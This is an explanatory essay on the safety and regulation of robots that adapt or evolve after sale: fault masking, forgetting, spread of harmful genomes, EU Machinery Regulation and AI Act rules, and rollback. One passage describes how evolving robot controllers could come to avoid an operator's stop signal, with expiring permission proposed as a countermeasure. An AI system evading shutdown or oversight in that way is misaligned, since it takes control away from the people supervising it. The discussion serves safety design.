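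*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reproduces the aircraft's behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96. It also proposes an adaptive controller with a proof of stability. As with a safety filter, such a proof applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model matches it.

The MH-96 proved reliable over 65 flights, and NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe the loss as the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The accident rate is unclear, though, without a count of the flights such vehicles have made.

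Compensating for faults is useful, but it can also hide them. Pilots usually didn't notice when an electronic component failed in flight, partly because the adaptive gain compensated for it. Similarly, a robot could compensate for a wearing motor until it could correct no further, then fail suddenly. Reporting the size of its corrections would give an operator some warning.

### Losing old skills

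A change that helps a robot now can erase an earlier ability. If the Khepera evolves larger front-sensor weights for a crowded room, it may lose the weights that let it drive quickly down a corridor. Researchers call severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on physical robot arms. They fine-tuned a large robot policy, π0.5, on a sequence of tasks such as stacking, hanging and folding, using 500 human demonstrations for each one-armed task and 300 for each two-armed task. The table gives scores out of 100, with partial credit, after training on the last of five one-armed tasks. The "rehearsal" policy also trained on stored demonstrations of earlier tasks.

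| Task, in order of training | New task only | With rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 100 |
| Second | 0 | 95 |
| Third | 20 | 100 |
| Fourth | 32 | 96 |
| Fifth | 85 | 95 |
| Average | 31.4 | 97.2 |

Without rehearsal, the policy could still learn new tasks well, but its scores on the first four tasks fell by an average of 81 points from their level just after it learned them. In a separate series of two-armed tasks, the average score was 38.3 without rehearsal and 97.2 with it.

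Storing 2% of the old demonstrations, or about ten per one-armed task, was enough to prevent any average loss. With 0.2%, performance on earlier tasks fell by about 9 points. The policy also had to train on the stored demonstrations often enough. When they made up only 5% of its training batches, performance on earlier tasks fell by about 21 points.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Zhu and colleagues point out that its tests were in simulation, where tasks are more alike and may have appeared in the policy's original training data. They also object that such tests scale the robot's movements using data from all the tasks, including ones the robot hasn't met yet. But they report that the paper also found that even a very small store of old examples helps, so the two studies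 agree on the remedy.

These policies learned from human demonstrations. Rehearsal would be harder for an evolving robot, because a stored demonstration can't show how a new controller would perform in an old situation. The robot would have to return to that situation or simulate it. ROBO-COP checks some older skills at its update gate and retrains the original policy on all its past examples each time. Zhu and colleagues think such retraining takes too much computation for a growing collection.

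An archive avoids forgetting by keeping the old controllers. At four bytes per weight, 1,000 Khepera controllers would take up only 72 kilobytes, whereas one copy of a policy with three billion weights would take up 6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The robot also needs a way to recognise when an old controller is suitable again, such as a record of the floor, light level or motor condition in which that controller worked.

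Separate slow and fast weights allow temporary changes without storing a whole controller for each situation:

working weight = slow weight + fast weight

The slow weight holds long-term skills, and the fast weight adapts quickly but fades. If the slow weight is 0.8 and a slippery floor requires a total of 0.5, the fast weight can move to −0.3 and then return to zero when the floor dries. The Hebbian e-puck used a simple version of this idea by restoring its evolved weights after each task. For large policies, Zhu and colleagues describe a related method that freezes the existing weights and trains a small added part, called an adapter, for each new task.

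### Faults that pass from robot to robot

Exchanging genomes can spread unsuitable controllers as well as good ones, as the damaged Thymio robot showed. A genome that scores well for a while before doing harm could be a more serious problem.

Suppose a genome makes a robot drive faster but overheats its motors after ten minutes. If the genome starts in one robot, and each robot with it passes it to one new robot every minute, a group of 64 robots would all be running it after six minutes, before the first motor failed.

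Under quarantine, a robot would run a new genome for a while before passing it on. The wait has to be longer than the fault takes to appear, in this case over ten minutes, and it slows the spread of good genomes as much as bad ones. Each robot would also need a safe older controller and a record of its genome's ancestry, so that it could stop using relatives of a genome that failed. Recombination complicates this because a child of a faulty genome may not inherit the harmful part. A robot out of radio range also wouldn't receive a warning that a genome had failed.

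odNEAT's tabu list offers limited protection. It can keep a known failure from returning, but it can't recognise a harmful genome that still has a good score.

Staged release suits a fleet with a central computer. A few robots try the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the rest of the fleet gets the update only if the test group does well. Rare faults take a long time to detect this way. If a new version causes an accident once in every 100 robot-hours on average, ten robots working for eight hours have only a 55% chance of revealing it. They would need about 30 hours to reach 95%.

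The two AgiBot fleets did not use staged release, in which a test group of robots gets each update first, so we can't tell from their results how many bad updates a test group would have caught. A fleet that shares one policy needs this test more than a swarm with varied genomes does, because a bad update affects every robot that receives it.

### Which safeguards have run with online evolution

Some of these safeguards come from evolutionary robotics, while others would have to be adapted from fields that make different assumptions about the controller.

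| Safeguard | Origin | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in routines for escaping or avoiding collisions | Evolutionary robotics | Physical robots during online evolution |
| Archive of past champions | Evolutionary robotics | A physical robot during online evolution, to collect good controllers and not to test forgetting |
| Tabu list | Evolutionary robotics | Part of odNEAT, which ran on physical Thymio robots |
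| Safe Bayesian optimisation | Machine learning and control | Physical quadrotors with a few settings to tune |
| Control barrier filter | Control theory | Can run behind any controller if its model of the robot is accurate |
| Minimum dwell time | Control theory | Proofs for stable linear systems |
| Rehearsal | Machine learning | Physical robot arms learning from demonstrations |

*Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026), a research agenda, proposes combining several kinds of limit. Fast control would run separately from slower changes to the software or body, the robot would begin to adapt only when a measurement crossed a threshold, and each period of adaptation would have a budget. These proposals have not been tested as safeguards, and a budget by itself only spreads the risk over more days. At a 0.5% chance of damage per trial, a limit of 20 trials a day keeps the daily risk to about 10%,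 but after 25 days and 500 trials, the total risk is again 92%.

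## Approving and supervising machines that change after sale

A safety test provides evidence about the version of the robot that was tested. Suppose 100 identical robots work a combined 10,000 hours without injuring anyone. A common rule of thumb divides three by the number of accident-free hours to get an upper limit on the accident rate, so their owner can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 accidents per 10,000 hours. If the robots then receive a new controller, those hours are evidence about the old one. If the fleet changes controllers every 10,000 hours, its owner can never establish a lower limit, even after years without an accident, unless someone can show that the changes don't affect safety. A robot that tries a new controller every 30 seconds collects only 30 seconds of evidence about each one.

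A manufacturer can test the full range of versions a robot may adopt, or prevent learning from changing the functions that protect people. EU law uses both approaches, in two regulations whose respective roles changed in July 2026.

### When a learning machine needs outside approval

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. The version first published gave the date as 14 January, which still appears in some guides. The consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers most robots sold for industrial work. It exempts machines built for temporary use in research laboratories, which probably include most of the experimental robots described so far.

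For most machines, the manufacturer assesses safety, declares that the machine complies and attaches the CE mark. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Four are familiar hazards such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components and built-in systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".

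A safety function, such as stopping when someone steps in front of a robot, protects people from a risk that could increase if the function fails. The notified body can examine a specimen of the design, check an individual machine, or approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system. If the learning system is built into a robot, this outside assessment covers only the learning system.

Ordinary devices for detecting people fall in this second tier, where the rules are easier to meet. Manufacturers can declare compliance themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law. A manufacturer can therefore sell a conventional laser scanner without involving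 a notified body, but must involve one for a scanner that learns.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and Cristal Standards (2025) reports considerable debate about the term among AI practitioners and lawyers. On a narrow reading it covers only systems that keep changing after sale, while on a broad reading it also covers a neural network that learned to recognise people before sale and hasn't changed since. It is also unclear exactly what counts as "machine learning". An evolved neural network probably qualifies, but a self-adjusting gain like the one in the X-15's MH-96 might not.

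Guidance may narrow the dispute, but it cannot change the wording of the law. The *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, include a sheet on the two learning categories. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, expects the Commission's official guide in the last quarter of 2026.

No machine, self-evolving or not, may change its own settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. Self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable, at the time of sale, from the way the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve, which for an evolving robot includes hazards from controllers that don't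 exist yet.

### Changes after sale under the AI Act

The EU AI Act deals with learning after sale more directly. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes AI safety components of regulated products that need third-party assessment. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider (the company responsible for the system) specified them in advance and documented them for the first assessment.

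A powered exoskeleton that helps a patient walk might learn how much force to add. If its maker had assessed and documented every level of assistance from 20% to 60%, the device could move between them without a new assessment. A change that allowed 80% would fall outside that assessment, and it would be a substantial modification if it affected compliance with the Act or changed the purpose for which the device was assessed.

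Article 15 adds a rule on feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. If the exoskeleton gave too much help, the patient might push less, and the device could classify this as weakness and help even more. The provider must reduce this risk as far as possible and include measures to address any loops that remain.

These rules no longer apply directly to a warehouse robot. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. From that date, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to products it still covers directly, such as medical robots.

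| | AI Act, for a medical robot | Machinery Regulation, for a warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules apply from | 2 August 2028 | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 |
| Planned change | Not substantial if the provider fixed and documented it for the first assessment | Not substantial if the manufacturer foresaw or planned it |
| Unplanned change | Substantial if it affects compliance or changes the assessed purpose | Substantial if it adds to the danger and requires certain new protective measures |
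| Feedback loops | Provider must reduce and mitigate them | No specific rule until the new requirements apply |

The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery requirements must reflect. The list includes the feedback-loop rule and the duty to document planned changes, but not Article 43. A robot maker may therefore have to describe planned changes in the AI Act's terms without the Act's explicit assurance that they need no new assessment. The Machinery Regulation's own exception for planned changes should often make a new assessment unnecessary anyway, but it doesn't specify how precise the plan has to be.

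The list for machinery also omits a duty that would help a company taking over an adapted robot. When someone other than the original provider becomes responsible for a high-risk system, for instance by substantially modifying it, the AI Act requires the original provider to cooperate. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, this includes disclosing known failure modes and giving technical access for testing.

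Trade unions and others have criticised the change. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that it leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific rules until 2028. The complaint is fair for matters such as the quality of training data, which the Machinery Regulation doesn't address in comparable detail. But the Regulation restricts self-modification, and the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for medical robots to the same date, so the change for machinery did not by itself cause the delay. Workers could still lose protection if the new requirements are weaker than the ones they replace.

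### What robot standards cover

Standards usually turn a broad legal duty into something an engineer can test. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. Both set requirements for functions such as stopping, but neither provides a procedure for approving a safety function that keeps modifying itself.

A more general standard, ISO 13849-1, shows why such a procedure is hard to write. It grades the safety-related parts of a control system by their probability of dangerous failure. At performance level d, a common requirement for detecting people near moving machines, the average probability must be below one in a million per hour. By the rule of thumb above, showing this through trials alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about three and a half years of continuous running for 96 robots. Engineers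 instead calculate the probability from the known failure rates of the parts and check the logic separately. This still works for the electronics of a learning scanner, but it doesn't show whether the network will recognise a crouching person after it has learned more.

The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses using AI inside a safety function and using a conventional safety function to guard AI-controlled equipment. It offers guidance but doesn't set a test for products to pass. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms that harmonised standards on AI were not yet available under the Regulation in August 2026. Until they are, the Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on recognised AI Act standards for high-risk systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers without harmonised standards to base their risk assessments on current technical standards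 and the state of science and technology. This leaves much of the assessment of a robot that evolves to the judgement of the manufacturer and the notified body.

### Two warehouse robots

A warehouse might use two four-legged robots to carry boxes among its staff. The first adapts its gait to the floor and to motor wear, within limits set before sale. A separate scanner with fixed software stops it when someone is in the way. The second can rewrite the program that controls when it avoids an obstacle and when it stops.

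| | Adapts its gait within limits | Rewrites its obstacle avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Probably none for the gait | Notified body for the learning safety system |
| What the maker must show | Every permitted gait is safe with the fixed scanner | No permitted rewrite can create a hazard |
| High-risk under the AI Act's test | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Change within the plan | No new approval | No new approval, if the plan is precise enough |

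The gait looks harmless, but it affects how well the scanner protects people. The distance a robot needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its rate of braking. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1.5 m/s², it needs 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres. If the scanner triggers a stop at 1.4 metres, the robot stops in time. Suppose it then evolves a gait that saves energy but can brake at only 1 m/s². It now needs about 1.58 metres and will hit a person standing still, although the scanner works exactly as it did in the test. The preset limits should therefore include stopping distance as well as step length and speed. Testing only the extreme settings won't be enough either, if some combination in the middle brakes worse.

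The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation also apply different tests to a gait controller. Under the amended AI Act, a system used only to optimise performance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A heavy robot that stumbles could crush someone's foot, so its gait controller might be a safety component under the AI Act without "ensuring" a safety function under the Machinery Regulation. The controller would probably still not be classed as high-risk, because that also depends on the product requiring third-party assessment, but a manufacturer can't be sure how authorities will read the two tests together.

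The main difficulty for the other robot is the ban on self-modifications that could lead to hazardous situations. Read strictly, "could" rules out almost any free rewriting of obstacle avoidance. But the Regulation must allow some self-evolving safety functions, because it lists them for assessment. One design that might qualify would let the robot enlarge the zone in which it stops for people but never shrink it below the tested size. The notified body could then examine the rule that limits the changes and the update gate that checks each one, rather than every future version.

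The manufacturer could also put a fixed safety filter behind the learned program. If the filter alone were enough to protect people, the learned program would arguably no longer ensure a safety function, and the robot would be in much the same legal position as the one with the adaptive gait. The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to separate learning from protection. The filter would need to be effective for every movement the learned program could command.

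The rules are least clear when a robot makes a dangerous change that nobody planned. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a substantial modification only if it meets two conditions. It must create a hazard or increase a risk, and it must require either new guards or devices that alter the safety control system or new measures for stability or strength. If a robot stopped recognising people in dark clothing, restoring its old software might solve the problem without any new guard, so the change might not count as a substantial modification, however dangerous it was.

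Even if it did count, the Regulation assigns the manufacturer's duties to the person who carries out the modification. A robot isn't a person, and its owner may only have switched it on. The original manufacturer is most likely to be responsible, since it designed the learning process and must correct, withdraw or recall products it has reason to think don't comply. Responsibility is harder to assign if the owner loosened the limits or supplied unusual training conditions. The official guide will cover substantial modification, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report from the construction equipment industry.

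### Controlling reproduction and stopping evolution

The warehouse robots change only their software. In *Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns* (2021), Eiben, Ellers, Meynen and Nyholm consider future robots that can reproduce and evolve physically. They discuss the risks that such robots could multiply out of control, evolve unwanted behaviour or come to dominate people. They propose keeping reproduction under central control, so that robots could not build offspring by themselves and people could stop reproduction by shutting the facility where robots are made.

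Building robot bodies only at a central facility seems practical, because robots can't yet make their own motors and electronics. The facility would also be a natural place to inspect each new robot before release. Closing it would stop production of new robots but would not affect those already at work.

Evolving software is harder to contain because embodied evolution has no central facility to shut down. A designer could require a central server to approve each genome before any robot runs it, but the system would no longer be embodied evolution, and it would fail in the remote places where a swarm most needs to adapt without help.

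Robots could evolve to avoid a stop signal. Selection favours whatever helps genomes spread, as it did when simulated robots gathered around a useless sun. If an operator regularly broadcast a signal that halted evolution nearby, genomes that kept their robots out of range would continue to spread, even if no robot represented avoiding the transmitter as a goal. Permission that expires would prevent this. Each robot could, for example, be allowed to exchange genomes for an hour after its last contact with the operator, then keep its current controller until the next contact. A genome that kept its robot out of range would then stop spreading when the hour ended.

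In their 2018 review, Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto call for ways for users to steer adaptation without constant monitoring. If each robot in a fleet of 96 proposed two changes a day and each change took five minutes to review, a person would need 16 hours a day to review them all. People could instead set the goals and limits, then review every change that affects safety and a sample of the rest. A surrogate model trained on users' judgements could help choose the sample.

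### What tight limits cost

Limits that make a robot easy to approve can also remove the reason for letting it adapt. Suppose the gait robot may move each setting by up to 10% from the tested value. That may be enough to compensate for a worn motor, but a robot that loses a leg could need a gait nothing like its normal one. Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot recovered so well because its repertoire included gaits that would have seemed pointless on an undamaged machine. A designer who sets narrow limits has to guess what will break, although online adaptation was supposed to make such guesses unnecessary.

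How much this matters depends on the consequences of stopping. In a warehouse, a robot that can't recover within its limits can stop and wait for a technician, so narrow limits may lose an hour's work. In a flooded mine, there may be nobody to retrieve the robot and nobody nearby for it to hurt, so it makes sense to allow much wider adaptation. The same robot could have different limits in different places, experimenting freely in a fenced area but using only approved changes among people. The Machinery Regulation's rules for autonomous mobile machines fit this idea reasonably well, since they permit operation in an enclosed, protected zone, with devices that detect people and obstacles, or with both where the risks require it.

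### Records, limits and a way back

The Machinery Regulation requires machines to identify the software they need for safe operation and to collect evidence of changes to their software or configuration. A log must trace each version of the safety software for five years after its upload, but it isn't clear whether a version that the robot evolved itself counts as "uploaded". Self-evolving systems must also record data about their safety-related decisions and keep it for one year.

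Storage limits don't justify leaving such versions out. Five years of Khepera-sized controllers, saved at 120 an hour, would fill less than 400 megabytes. Daily copies of a policy with three billion weights would take about 11 terabytes over the same period, which a company's server could hold even if the robot couldn't.

A useful record of a controller version should include its weights, its parents, the tests it passed, the robot that ran it and the condition of that robot's body. For epigenetic-style adaptation, it must also include the marks or sensor connections. Hebbian weights can change many times a second, so a robot could save them at intervals, along with the sensor readings in between. Engineers could then reconstruct the controller at the moment of an accident.

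Access to records also matters. Social Europe describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to detect a colleague and leaves no record from which the driver could find out why. The logs required by the Machinery Regulation would help an investigation, but the regulation requires them only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance to national authorities on request. It doesn't give the driver or a safety representative a right to see them.

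Readable controllers, such as behaviour trees, make the records easier to use because an engineer can find the rule that failed. Checking rules takes time, so a robot should not adopt new ones faster than people can check those that matter for safety. If the controller is a large neural network, supervisors have to rely more on tests and externally enforced limits. The learning process should not be able to alter the program that enforces those limits.

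The remaining requirement is a tested way to restore an earlier controller. For autonomous mobile machines, the Machinery Regulation provides for a supervisory function that lets a person remotely start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. Read literally, this function may do nothing else, so restoring a controller would need a separate procedure. The earlier controller may also no longer suit the robot, since one approved when the motors were new could make a worn robot fall. Cutting the power could drop a legged robot on someone's foot. The operator should regularly test the earlier controller on the robot in its current condition, and keep a simpler fallback, such as slowly sitting down, in case that controller fails too.
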